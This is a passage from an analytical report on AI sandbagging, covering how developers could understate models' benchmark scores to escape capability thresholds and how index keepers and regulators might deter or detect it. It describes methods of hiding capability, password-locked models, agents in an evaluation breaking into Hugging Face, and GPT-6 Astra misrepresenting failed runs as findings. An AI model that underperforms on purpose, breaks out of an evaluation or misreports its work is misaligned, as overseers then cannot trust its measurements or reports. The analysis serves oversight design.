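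A 3-point drop is also close to the limit of what the index can distinguish. In data from September 2026, before the Bayesian change, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 a value of 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. If Anthropic had lowered the model's score by 3 points, it would still have been inside that interval, but the model would have dropped from first place to below GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The change in rank could matter if a rule applied only to the industry's best model.

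A developer with an unexpectedly strong model could hide more. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November. Epoch AI's September trend line had put the frontier at about 168 for that week. Anthropic could have made the model look on schedule by hiding about 6 points, or five months of progress. The gap is approximate because the two figures come from different versions of the index. Checking scores against the trend still has limits, since a hidden breakthrough would look like normal progress.

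The conversion to time assumes average progress of 14 points a year, at which 3 hidden points equal 2.6 months. If progress is now faster, 3 points equal less time, although the model's real capability is still 3 points above its reported value.

### Why stable rankings are not enough

An index keeper might check the index by removing a few suspect benchmarks and seeing whether the models' ranking changes. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, shows why this check can miss a problem. Zhu studied how fast AI services are getting cheaper at a given level of quality, which he measured with a capability scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores. The scale resembles the ECI and has a correlation of 0.93 with it across 504 models.

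Ten benchmarks linked the older and newer parts of Zhu's scale. Six of them worked differently for models released in different years, possibly because some models had seen the questions in training. When Zhu removed these six and rebuilt the scale, the ranking of the models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old and new orders. But with each capability estimate treated as exact, the estimated annual fall in quality-adjusted prices shrank from about 59% to 32%.

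A price index uses the distances between models' scores as well as their order. On the new scale, buyers appeared to pay about half as much for each additional unit of capability, so the same improvement in models counted as a smaller fall in price.

The size of this effect depends on how the calculation handles errors in the capability estimates. A second method gave a similar slowdown, but under the method Zhu had chosen in advance, the slowdown was much smaller and could have been due to chance. The average capability gain also changed little, from 1.48 to 1.55 standard deviations. Zhu's result is therefore no reason to doubt the ECI's 14 points a year. It also concerns scores that may be too high, whereas deliberate underperformance makes them too low.

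A rule that applies to a "significantly" better model, or to any model above a fixed number of points, depends on how far apart scores are, not just on how models rank. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes using the ECI for safety thresholds of this kind. Before relying on the ECI for this, a regulator should check how far its values move when suspect benchmarks are removed.

### Private benchmarks

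In its plan, AI Futures Project prefers an index that includes some private benchmarks. Developers who never see the tasks can't train a model to fail those specific tasks. They also don't know exactly what an honest score would be, which makes it harder to adjust the scores one by one until they are consistent with each other.

Private tasks also stay informative for longer. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that once questions leak into training data, much of the useful signal comes from the few that are still hard, unleaked and close to the frontier.

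Keeping benchmark questions secret does little to stop a developer from lowering its model's performance overall. A model with less time to reason will do worse even on tasks its developer has never seen, and the password-locked models in *AI Sandbagging* also hid their abilities on unfamiliar questions. Private benchmarks are expensive to write and may not stay private. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can record the questions as the evaluator sends them. It is also harder for outsiders to check the index keeper's work, because they can't read the questions or repeat the test.

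### Limits on any one benchmark's influence

An index keeper could also limit how far any single score moves the index, for instance by estimating a model's capability from each benchmark separately and taking the median. In the five-benchmark example, lowering one score would then have no effect, however large the drop. The developer would have to lower three of the five to move the index.

Using a median, or limiting how far one benchmark can move the index, makes the index less precise. When errors follow a normal distribution, a median needs about 57% more data than an average to be equally precise, and data on new models is already scarce. A limit also discards real information when only one or two benchmarks are still hard enough to separate the best models.

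Limits on individual benchmarks can also fail if several benchmarks measure the same thing. *BenchScope* (2026) examined a ranking of more than 4,500 models based on six equally weighted benchmarks. Two of them, BBH and MMLU-Pro, had a correlation of 0.96, so the ranking in effect counted one ability twice. Removing MMLU-Pro left the order broadly intact but dropped the leading model to fourth place. A limit should therefore apply to a group of similar benchmarks, which requires someone to decide how to group them.

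A regulator worried mainly about low scores could go further and give extra weight to a model's best results. A model can fail a test for many reasons but is unlikely to do well on a hard private test by accident. AIgazine's *Epoch AI updates capability index with stronger benchmarking method* reports that the ECI now takes each model's strongest result across different settings. That would defeat the trick with Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning if someone had tested the better setting. But an index that favours high scores will overrate models that have seen the questions, and models with more test runs will have more chances of a lucky result.

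### Unannounced weights

Epoch AI publishes the formula for the ECI, and *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) describes how outsiders rebuilt the Bayesian version in ordinary statistical software. *Frontier Lag* (2026), which checks whether academic papers test up-to-date models, includes the benchmark scores behind the index in its public data. A developer that wanted a lower ECI could use this material to find which set of scores to lower with the least sacrifice.

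An index keeper could make this harder by keeping the weights secret until the results are in. That would hinder a developer that wants to lower only one or two scores, but not one that lowers them all. Keeping the choice of benchmarks secret would probably help more, since *BenchScope* found that it affected the ranking more than the weights did. Even without secrecy, a developer's calculation can go out of date because the ECI's selection changes. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) for July, seven newly tracked benchmarks had just joined the index.

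Keeping the weights secret makes the index keeper less accountable. A company that has to delay a product because of its score will want to check the calculation, and it may suspect that the keeper chose the weights after seeing the results. The keeper could address this suspicion by depositing the weights with a third party before each round of testing and publishing them afterwards. Each set would then stay secret for only that round.

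### Missing scores

A developer can lower its index value by leaving out a true result. Suppose the model in the example had scored 60% on the middle benchmark, 10 points more than its other scores predict. Leaving that result out would lower $C$ by about 0.15 under least squares, as much as reporting a true score of 50% as 40%. Epoch AI worries about the opposite problem, developers that publish only flattering results. It reduces this problem by running its own tests and collecting independent ones whatever the outcome. This helps with both problems, but only for models that outsiders can test.

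A developer can keep a model off the index by withholding enough results. The ECI now includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. The requirement avoids very unreliable estimates, but a developer could keep a model unrated by publishing only three results, or by pushing a fourth below 10%. If a rule applied only to models with an index value, staying unrated would be better for the developer than a low score.

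A regulator could require results on a fixed list of benchmarks and fill any gap with an unfavourable assumption, such as the best score that any rival has achieved. A developer would then never gain by omitting a result. But the assumption would be unfair to a developer whose model cannot process images, for example, or to a small company that cannot afford every test. A reviewer would have to assess exceptions for such cases, and a developer might claim one that it did not deserve.

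A gentler rule would compare the threshold with the upper end of a model's interval instead of its central value. For Claude Fable 5, this would have meant using 165.8 instead of 162.5. Fewer scores usually mean a wider interval, so a developer that withheld results would tend to face the restriction sooner. Honest developers would also face it sooner, by about 12 weeks for a model like Fable 5 (3.3 points at 14 points a year). A developer that had lowered all its scores consistently could still stay below the threshold.

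## Judging whether reputation is enough to deter

A developer that lowers its own scores can damage its reputation in two ways. Customers, investors and job applicants may believe the scores and go to a rival, or someone may discover that the scores were false, which gives people less reason to believe anything else the developer reports. The developer is certain to look weak as soon as it reports the scores, but it loses trust only if it gets caught. A company can therefore care a great deal about its reputation and still have little reason to fear exposure over a false score that nobody can check.

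### When a low score pays

Let $G$ be what the developer gains from the low score, such as an earlier release or more computing power for research. $L$ is the cost of looking weak, $q$ is the chance of exposure and $P$ is the cost of exposure. Deliberate underperformance pays only if

$$G > L + qP.$$

The chance of exposure must be at least $(G-L)/P$ to deter deliberate underperformance. The table shows this minimum for some invented amounts, in any unit of money.

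| Situation | $G$ | $L$ | $P$ | Chance of exposure needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 100 | 40 | 500 | 12% |
| Unreleased model, which customers never see | 100 | 0 | 500 | 20% |
| Released model, larger gain | 200 | 40 | 500 | 32% |
| Unreleased model, mild cost of exposure | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100% |

Nobody has measured these amounts for a real AI developer, so the condition is better for comparing cases than for predicting what a company will do.

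The developer acts on its own estimate of $q$, which may be wrong. That estimate should cover the whole period in which the truth could come out. Three independent 5% chances of exposure combine to about 14%, which would be enough to deter the developer of the released model in the first row. Exposure deters more strongly if it comes early enough to cancel the gain, in which case a 10% chance would be enough in that row.

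False accusations weaken deterrence. Suppose an honest developer has a 5% chance of being wrongly accused and would suffer as much as a guilty one that is exposed. If a 12% chance of exposure would be enough to deter cheating without false accusations, the chance now has to be 17%, so that cheating still adds 12 percentage points to the developer's risk.

Being caught may also hurt a company less than it would for other kinds of cheating, such as inflating scores. A company that lowered its scores has a better product than it advertised, which might even impress customers. Most of $P$ would have to come from regulators, employees and members of the public who had relied on the score. Criticism can work quickly, as it did over Fable 5's hidden limits, but Anthropic had disclosed those limits in its own system card.

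### What score inflation says about the two costs

Truong, Wang and colleagues write in *Strategic Evaluation* that leaderboard results translate "directly into market positioning, investment, and regulatory attention", but they give no data for this. Zhu's price data are consistent with the claim, since buyers pay more for models that measure as more capable, but they may be responding to the ability itself rather than the score.

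Companies' efforts to raise their scores are better evidence. In April 2025 Meta announced that its Llama 4 Maverick model ranked second on LMArena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Meta had submitted an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the public release later ranked 32nd. Meta's announcement did mention the experimental version, but LMArena said the company should have made the difference clearer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on LMArena before the launch.

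Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* describes "benchmaxxing", an extreme case in which developers chase high scores while their models lag in the abilities the tests are meant to measure. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more, which would make their models look closer to proprietary ones than they are.

So developers seem to think a low score hurts them. But the Llama 4 episode gives less reason to think that the risk of exposure deters them. Anyone could download the released model and compare it, and Meta went ahead anyway. Either it thought its disclosure was sufficient or it didn't expect the embarrassment to do much harm.

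Truong and colleagues describe a game in which an evaluator announces how it will choose and score tasks, the developer then chooses what kind of model to build, and the developer's payoff is the published score. If the evaluator announces a fixed list of tasks, the developer has no reason to do well on anything else, but if it draws tasks at random from a hidden pool, the developer does best by improving on everything that might come up.

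The tasks become less secret as the developer sees more draws. Under the assumptions of Truong and colleagues' model, the upper bound on the resulting harm grows in proportion to $m/(m+N)$, where $m$ is the number of draws seen so far and $N$ is the total number of tasks. With 400 tasks, the bound reaches 20% of its maximum after 100 draws and 50% after 400. Drawing fewer tasks in each round slows this but makes the scores noisier, so they recommend continually correcting the pool.

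They assume that developers want high scores, but much of their reasoning also applies to developers that want low ones. A developer that knows which tests a rule will use can do badly on those and well on the tests that customers read about. If the evaluator draws at random from a pool that includes the popular tests, the developer has to do badly on the whole pool or risk an obvious mismatch between its scores. This raises $L$ and makes underperformance more expensive, but only for a model that customers can buy.

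### Unreleased models

A developer that keeps its best model for its own researchers has no customers to lose by understating its capabilities. Investors and job applicants may still want to know how capable it is, but the developer can show them the real results in private. This would create more witnesses, which would raise $q$ somewhat.

Outsiders will often discover what a model can do when it, or something like it, eventually goes on sale, but this may come too late. If the developer has already used the model for six months of restricted research, later exposure can't undo that research. And if the first model on sale is a newer version, its ability doesn't prove what the older one could do.

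Outside evaluators can see more, but they can't always publish what they see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes an evaluation with unusually deep access. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions and disclose whether its findings depended significantly on redacted material. In a dispute about a false score, the public might therefore have only the evaluator's word against the company's.

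Reputation alone is too weak here. In the example, something else has to bring the chance of exposure up to 20%.

### Danger tests that customers ignore

Few customers choose a model for its score on a test of biological weapons knowledge, so a low score loses the developer few, if any, sales and may be good publicity.

Abilities tend to go together, so a model that excels at ordinary biology but fails a related danger test should attract attention. That makes exposure more likely, but the developer still loses nothing by looking weak on the danger test. Such a gap can also have an honest explanation, as when Moonshot removed hacking data from Kimi's training. A regulator should therefore assume that customers provide no deterrence on these tests.

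### Limits that bind all rivals alike

Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposed common limits as ones each developer could adopt individually. Suppose every company agrees to stop at an ECI of 175, and one secretly builds a model at 178 but reports 174. That company looks about as good as any rival that kept the agreement, so $L$ is close to zero. If it sells the model, customers may notice that the model is better than the alternatives, and the company would gain sales by cheating.

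The gain can also grow with time. Larsen and colleagues point out that companies would keep finding better training methods while a limit on pretraining was in force. A company that broke the limit could use these methods to catch up quickly on the progress it had missed. Its lead would be greater the longer its rivals kept to the limit.

Reputation can still deter underperformance when companies face common limits. Under industry-wide computing minimums like those AI Futures Project proposes, a leading company that scored low would lose customers while its rivals shared the benefit, so the reputational argument holds well. The leading companies could avoid this problem by agreeing to lower their scores together and keep the same ranking, but then people at several companies would know the secret.

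### Customers who judge by use

A company that buys AI services can try several models on its own work and ignore the published scores. Epoch AI says a highly specialized model may receive a low ECI score despite being very capable in its field. A developer whose customers are mostly programmers might therefore look weak on the index without losing many of them. If $L$ fell from 40 to 10 in the example, the chance of exposure needed for deterrence would rise from 12% to 18%.

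But these same customers can see that the model is better than its score, which raises the chance of exposure. This could help deter underperformance on a released model with many users, especially if some of them run their own tests and publish the results. But most customers have no reason to report that a product works better than expected, and they can't expose a developer that understated the capabilities of a version they don't use.

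### Volkswagen's diesel cars

In 2006 Volkswagen was designing a diesel engine for the United States, where stricter limits on nitrogen oxides were about to take effect. The company admitted in its 2017 guilty plea that its engineers realized they could not meet the limits with an engine that would attract enough buyers. They wrote software that recognized an official test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and the pattern of speeds. The car ran its emission controls fully during a test but reduced them on the road, where emissions could reach 40 times the legal limit.

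This let Volkswagen sell an affordable, economical car as "clean diesel" when it wanted to become the world's largest carmaker and needed to grow in America. The cars went on sale in 2008, and the deception lasted until September 2015. By then the software was in about 11 million vehicles worldwide.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, was not looking for fraud when it commissioned the tests that exposed Volkswagen's cheating. It expected American diesels to be clean and wanted to use them as an example for Europe. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University put portable measuring equipment into two Volkswagens and a BMW and drove them on ordinary roads. Both Volkswagens had passed in the laboratory, but on the road the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The BMW mostly stayed within the limit.

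The researchers published their results in May 2014. For more than a year Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions. It recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulator tested them again and found their emissions still too high. Volkswagen confessed only after American regulators threatened to withhold approval for its next models.

Volkswagen's shares lost about a third of their value in two trading days, and its chief executive resigned within the week. Two of its employees went to prison in the United States. By 2020 the emissions scandal had cost the company more than €31 billion, largely in fines, settlements, repairs and repurchased cars. Customers were more forgiving: Volkswagen sold more vehicles in 2016 than in 2015 and overtook Toyota as the world's largest carmaker.

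The prospect of such a loss had not deterred Volkswagen, partly because it had little reason to expect one. Its software could recognize the laboratory conditions of official tests, so exposure seemed unlikely. Earlier penalties had also been small. In 1974 Volkswagen paid $120,000 to settle a complaint about devices that switched off emission controls. Volkswagen later said that even in 2015 its lawyers had cited a $100 million penalty against Hyundai and Kia, or about $91 a car, as the highest so far. A company that expects a fine of that size and stands to earn much more may cheat even if it is sure it will be caught.

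The decision also had different consequences for the people making it than for the company. An engineer who reported that the engine could not meet the limits would have disappointed senior managers immediately, while any scandal would come years later and mainly hurt the company. Someone preparing an AI model for a test shortly before a planned launch could be in much the same position.

The comparison with AI breaks down in several places, and most of the differences make AI harder to police:

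- The researchers could get hold of a car without Volkswagen's permission. Nobody can do that with an unreleased model.
- Nitrogen oxides have a physical unit and the law set a fixed limit. A model that scores higher in a second test may simply have had better tools or more time.
- Volkswagen deceived customers and regulators in the same direction, since both wanted clean cars. It did not have to look weak, and exposure gave buyers a reason to sue. A customer who received a better model than the score suggested would have little to sue over.
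- The cars stayed on the road for years, so the evidence did too. An AI developer may need to hide a model's ability for only a few months before the model is out of date.

The third difference has opposing effects on deterrence. An AI developer with a model on the market has to give up some commercial appeal to cheat, whereas Volkswagen did not.

### Rewards for showing ability

A regulator can also change the calculation by making honesty more profitable. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, study how to set rules for AI agents whose aims and abilities are unknown. They start from the observation that a strong agent can fail a hard test on purpose, but a weak agent can't pass one by pretending.

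In their sandbagging example, an AI takes a test, and its user then sets a cap on how far the AI may go, such as a spending limit. The AI has an ability $c$ between 0 and 1. It also has a bias $b$, meaning how far the action it prefers lies above the one its user would want. With full knowledge of both, the user would choose the cap

$$\min(c,\;1-b).$$

Suppose bias rises with ability according to $b=0.4c-0.1$. An AI with an ability of 0.75 would have a bias of 0.2 and an ideal cap of 0.75. The strongest AI, with an ability of 1, would have a bias of 0.3 and should get a tighter cap of 0.70. But it can deliberately score 0.75 on the test and get the looser cap. Bergemann and colleagues prove that when bias rises with ability, the user can do no better than setting the same cap for every AI, so the test is useless.

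If bias falls as ability rises, the problem disappears. With $b=0.5-0.4c$, the ideal cap is still 0.75 at an ability of 0.75 but rises to 0.90 at an ability of 1. The strong AI gets more freedom by showing what it can do, and the weak one can't imitate it. The test then works as well as knowing the AI's ability in advance. In general, agents show their full ability only if a higher score never leads to a lower cap.

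A pacing rule breaks that condition by design, because it restricts developers more as their models improve. Applied to companies, the result is a warning about rules that rely on scores alone. In the example, the user cannot expose a false score, and the AI loses no customers by looking weak. A developer with an unreleased model that nobody else can test is in the same position.

The regulator could compensate by attaching a benefit to a high score, such as a faster safety review or priority for government contracts. If this benefit is worth $R$, the chance of exposure needed for deterrence falls to $(G-L-R)/P$. With $R=30$, that is 6% instead of 12% for the released model and 14% instead of 20% for the unreleased one. The benefit should stay smaller than the cost of the restriction, or it would work against pacing by rewarding developers for building stronger models.

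Unlike the agents in the model, companies can also fake ability to some extent. They can train an AI system on leaked questions, or submit a specially tuned version, as Meta did. Rewarding high scores would tempt them to do this again, so the regulator would need private tests.

Bergemann and colleagues also show that a designer could keep several AI agents honest by scoring their reports about one another, if each has different beliefs about the others. This method applies less well to AI companies. They do know something about their rivals' models, but the method relies on rewards that can cost the designer nothing and have no upper limit. Regulators have budgets, and a company could gain by accusing a competitor.

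### Heavy penalties in place of frequent audits

Economists have long argued that a penalty can make up for rare inspections if it is large enough. In the released-model example, raising $P$ from 500 to 5,000 reduces the exposure chance needed from 12% to 1.2%. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, examine when this works for AI agents that can hide what they did. They find that rare random audits deter every type of agent under three conditions:

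- Evidence of the violation survives attempts to conceal it.
- The agent can't find out in advance whether it will face an audit.
- The penalty can grow beyond the loss of the reward for the task.

The condition about evidence matters most, because larger penalties can't always make up for missing evidence. Let $a$ be the chance of an audit and $d$ the chance that an audit finds the violation despite the concealment, so that $q=ad$. If a regulator needs a 12% chance of exposure and $d$ is 60%, it must audit 20% of models. If $d$ is 10%, auditing every model gives only a 10% chance. A penalty ten times as large would lower the required chance to 1.2%, which the regulator could reach by auditing 12% of models. But if the developer can erase the evidence completely, $d$ is zero and no penalty is large enough.

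More auditing can also make the remaining violations harder to find. Gans and Holden show that it deters some agents while the others put more effort into concealment, so the share of violators caught can fall. If a regulator finds fewer cases after increasing its audits, developers have not necessarily become more honest.

They apply the model to an incident in July 2026, when AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The worst penalty the agents expected was disqualification, which could make them lose only the credit for the task. Most of the tasks they discussed had never been solved by any OpenAI model, so without cheating they had little credit to lose, and trying to cheat was never worse for them than stopping.

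A pacing rule could have the same flaw. If the only consequence of a false score is that the regulator applies the restriction the developer should have faced anyway, a developer with an unreleased model loses nothing by underperforming on purpose. Deterrence requires a further consequence, whether reputational damage or a legal penalty.

A company can penalize an AI agent it trains as heavily as it likes, but penalties for companies are limited, since a company can't pay more than it owns and a government may hesitate to ruin an important one. In *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, Jin, Sokol and Wagman model a regulated firm that faces limited penalties. The firm may comply, cause harm until the regulator recognizes it, or keep redesigning the violation so that the regulator has to detect it again. A developer caught training a model to fail tests could similarly switch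 to weak elicitation, which is harder to prove. Jin and colleagues find that better monitoring with AI can lead a firm to stop once it is caught instead of continually redesigning the violation, though the firm still causes harm until then.

Surprise is also harder to achieve with companies. A developer knows when it is about to release a model, and an auditor who needs access to its computers usually has to ask for it. Auditors based permanently inside the company would avoid this problem, because the developer couldn't tell which model they would examine next.

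Gans and Holden also suggest reducing the gain from a violation, for instance by giving agents credit for stopping. The equivalent for developers would be to treat a company leniently if it corrects its own false score. Leniency has limits, because a fine low enough to make confession attractive may be too low to deter the false score.

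## Screening published scores for signs of underperformance

An index keeper can look for deliberate underperformance in published scores without access to the model or the company. Each check compares a score with a prediction based on the model's other scores, another tester's result, the developer's previous model or a similar source. The index keeper flags a score that falls far enough below the prediction. Models from honest developers also fall short for many reasons, so the index keeper needs to know how often that happens.

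### Residuals across benchmarks

For each benchmark in its index, Epoch AI publishes a curve showing the expected score at each ECI value, plotted over actual results. Anyone can use the curve to find a model's residual, the difference between its actual and expected scores.

Suppose the curve predicts 50% on a benchmark with 300 questions and the model scores 40%. The standard error, the typical variation from the luck of which questions are on the test, is

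$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{300}}\approx 2.9\ \text{percentage points}.$$

The 10-point shortfall is 3.5 standard errors. Luck alone would produce one that large less than once in 3,000 tries, which looks damning.

But honest models also have different strengths, so their scores would differ from the prediction however long the test was. If they typically differ by 8 points, the total standard deviation is $\sqrt{8^2+2.9^2}\approx 8.5$ points, and the same shortfall is only 1.2 standard deviations. About one honest model in eight would do that badly. A longer test hardly helps, because even with 3,000 questions the total standard deviation would be about 8 points.

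The 8 points are a realistic assumption. Ho and colleagues found that their predictions explained 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results, and 71% on those with more than 25. If models' scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 20 points, the typical prediction errors are about 9 and 11 points, respectively. The scatter differs between benchmarks, and *A benchmark is a sensor* treats it as the main limit on how precisely each one measures a model. Small shortfalls are easier to detect on benchmarks with little scatter, so an index keeper should examine those most closely.

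The index keeper should also leave the suspect benchmark out when calculating its predicted score. Otherwise the low score pulls down the index value, and with it the prediction, which makes the residual smaller. In the earlier five-benchmark example, lowering the middle score by 10 points left a residual of only 6 points. The other four benchmarks alone would still predict 50%, so the residual would be the full 10 points.

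A model's score on a benchmark is better compared with its scores in the same field than with its scores across all fields. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones. A model can still do worse in a whole field for innocent reasons. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the ECI overall, 170 on its mathematics version and 164 on its software engineering version. Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher on software engineering (167) than overall (164). GPT-6 Astra's profile might look suspicious if a rule limited software ability, but programmers are important customers, and faking that weakness would have hurt OpenAI commercially.

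A developer trying to escape a rule has the most reason to lower the scores that the rule uses. The index keeper can average the residuals on those benchmarks, which may reveal a shortfall too small to notice in any single score. Five scores that are each 8 points below the prediction would be unremarkable separately, but their average would be 2.1 standard deviations below it if the prediction errors for honestly tested models were independent. Errors in the same field tend to be correlated, however, and a correlation of 0.3 would reduce the figure to 1.4.

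None of this catches a developer that lowers all its scores consistently, because that leaves no residual.

### Public and private versions of a test

Some benchmarks have a public version and a private one of similar difficulty. Models tend to do better on the public version, since some of its questions may have leaked into their training data. If a developer trained its model to fail the public questions, the model could do worse on the public version instead.

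The public and private versions of a benchmark are never equally hard, so the index keeper has to compare a suspect model's scores with those of other models on both versions. Suppose each version has 200 questions, and models of similar ability average 60% on the public version and 55% on the private one. The suspect model scores 50% on the public version and 57% on the private one. Its score rises by 7 points where the others' fall by 5, a difference of 12 points. The standard error of the gap between its two scores is about 5 points, so the difference is roughly 2.4 standard errors. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because the gap also varies among honestly tested models depending on how many leaked questions they have seen.

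A strong model can also do worse on the public version of a test than on a private one because the public answer key contains errors. Understanding AI, a newsletter, notes that around 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, contain errors, so a score much above 93% is impossible without cheating. On a private version with a corrected key, a very good model could score several points higher.

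A developer can avoid this pattern by turning down the model's reasoning, which affects both versions.

### Results from developers and outside testers

Developers know how to get the best results from their own models and usually want to. If a developer reports a much lower score than an outsider does for the same model, the gap is therefore worth asking about, although AutomationBench shows that different test setups can easily produce one.

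The comparison works best if the outsider tests every model in the same way. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, runs every component benchmark itself before combining the scores, according to its *Capability Indexes Methodology*. Epoch AI combines results from its own tests, which use consistent setups, with results gathered elsewhere, which Ho and colleagues note generally don't use the same supporting software for every model.

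With a consistent set of outside results, the index keeper can subtract the outside score from the developer's score on each benchmark. A developer might report scores 5 points higher than the outside results on the coding tests that customers look at, and 5 points lower on the tests that a pacing rule uses. Carelessness would not normally produce that combination, so the developer should have to explain it.

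Index values can also differ between testers even when no developer has deliberately lowered a score. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article. On Epoch AI's version, the two models are roughly tied. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one, which might account for the 3-point gap.

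If the developer has weakened the model itself, both testers will get the same low score. The check also works only if outsiders can use the model.

### A model and its predecessors

A new model normally does at least as well as the one it replaces. Comparing the two on each benchmark cancels out a company's lasting strengths and weaknesses, which is an advantage over ordinary residuals. Another poor result on questions about images is little evidence of deliberate underperformance if the company's models have always been poor at them, but the evidence is stronger if the new model improves everywhere except on the benchmarks that trigger a restriction.

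A single release that gains less than expected on the overall index is weak evidence of deliberate underperformance. 机器之心 gives values of 169.9 for Claude Fable 5, 174.6 for Fable 5.1 and 179.4 for Fable 5.2 on Anthropic's version of the index, so each update added nearly 5 points. If the next release added nothing, and each value were as uncertain as Epoch AI's value for Fable 5, which has a 90% interval of 3.3 points either way, the shortfall would be about 1.7 standard deviations of the difference between two values.

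The Bayesian version of the ECI allows a more direct check, since it estimates the probability that one model is more capable than another. Bogaart and colleagues report a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Fable 5.1. An index keeper could calculate the same figure for a model and its predecessor. If the probability were only 50% for a model marketed as a major upgrade, there would be good reason to ask the developer for an explanation.

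A developer's new model sometimes scores lower than its previous one even though the developer hasn't held it back. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 about two months after o1, and it scored 137 on Anthropic's index against 142.5 for o1. GPT-4.5 was a larger model but lacked o1's training in step-by-step reasoning. This difference in training also affects which trend a score should be compared with. According to Epoch AI, the best scores have risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A model without reasoning would soon look suspicious if the index keeper judged it by the faster trend, even if its developer hadn't held it back.

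Rapid progress can also hide a reduction in capability. Kimi K3.1 Pro was far better at hacking than its predecessor, even though Moonshot had removed hacking data from the newer model's training. Without Moonshot's disclosure, someone comparing the two models would have seen only a large improvement.

### Easy questions missed and hard ones passed

Answers to individual questions provide more evidence of underperformance than the total score does. A weak model mostly fails the hard questions, whereas a strong model made to fail at random misses easy and hard ones alike.

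Suppose a test has 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones. A strong model can answer 98% of the easy ones and 82% of the hard ones correctly, for a total of 90%. To lower the total to 60%, its developer makes it give wrong answers to a third of the questions it can answer correctly. The table compares the result with that of an honest model with the same total.

| Model | Easy questions | Hard questions | Total |
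|---|---|---|---|
| Honest weaker model | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Strong model, answers spoiled at random | 65% | 55% | 60% |

The honest model should get about 45 easy questions right, with a standard deviation of about 2. The sabotaged one gets about 33, nearly 6 standard deviations fewer. Educational testers use similar methods, called person-fit statistics, to find students who copied or didn't try.

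The index keeper has to judge difficulty by how other AI models do, since models often struggle with things that people find easy, and vice versa. It should also separate wrong answers from missing ones, because an easy question can go unanswered when a safeguard blocks it or the model runs out of tokens. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment on other models in which GPT-6 Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The same error in an automated screen could lead to a false accusation against a developer.

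A careful developer can easily make a model fail the hard questions first by giving it less time to reason, which tends to hurt performance most on hard problems. Copying a weaker model answer by answer would also work in principle, but van der Weij and colleagues had only limited success with it. Checking whether errors fall mainly on hard questions is therefore better at detecting crude sabotage than good imitations of a weaker model. The check also requires the individual answers, and a published score is usually just a total.

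### Multiple-choice scores below chance

Random guessing on a four-option multiple-choice test should give a score of about 25%. Even GPT-2, an early and very weak language model, scored 32.4% on MMLU, according to Understanding AI. A score well below 25% suggests that the model can identify the right answers and is avoiding them.

On a test with 200 questions, guessing gives an average of 50 correct answers, with a standard deviation of

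$$\sqrt{200\times 0.25\times 0.75}\approx 6.1.$$

On a 200-question test with four options per question, a model that scores 15% has 30 correct answers, about 3.3 standard deviations below the 50 expected by chance. Random guessing would produce a score that low less than once in a thousand attempts.

The score also gives a rough estimate of the model's true ability. Suppose the model can answer a share $k$ of the questions correctly, but deliberately gets all of those wrong and guesses the rest. Its expected score is $(1-k)/4$, so a score of 15% means $k$ is 40%. The same model would have scored about 55% if it had answered honestly.

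Psychologists have used this idea since the 1970s to detect feigned impairment, for example in people who claim memory loss while seeking compensation for an injury. In the Test of Memory Malingering, the person sees 50 drawings and then 50 pairs, each with one drawing from the first set and one new one. They have to pick the drawing they saw before. Someone with no memory of the drawings would get about 25 right by guessing, and would have only about a 2% chance of getting 17 or fewer. A score that low is strong evidence that the person remembers the drawings and is choosing the wrong ones.

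Few people who fake impairment score below chance, so psychologists usually use a much higher cutoff. The memory test is easier than it looks, and most people with real brain injuries get at least 45 of the 50 pairs right. A score of 38 is well above chance but lower than most of those patients get.

An index keeper could hide questions in a benchmark that look advanced but that much weaker models can answer. A developer that couldn't identify them might make its model fail too many. The questions would have to be private, since otherwise the developer could identify them by testing an old model first.

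Models can also score below chance without deliberate underperformance. A question that a safeguard blocks often counts as wrong, so the index keeper should include only the questions the model answered. The scoring software may misread the model's choice. Some tests include wrong options based on common misconceptions, and a model that has learned those misconceptions will do worse than random guessing. Comparing the score with other models' scores on the same questions would reveal most of these problems.

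Even a convincing result can't show whether the developer trained the model to fail or the model underperformed without the developer's knowledge. The test also detects nothing if a developer sets its target score at 40% instead of 15%.

### Benchmark scores and real work

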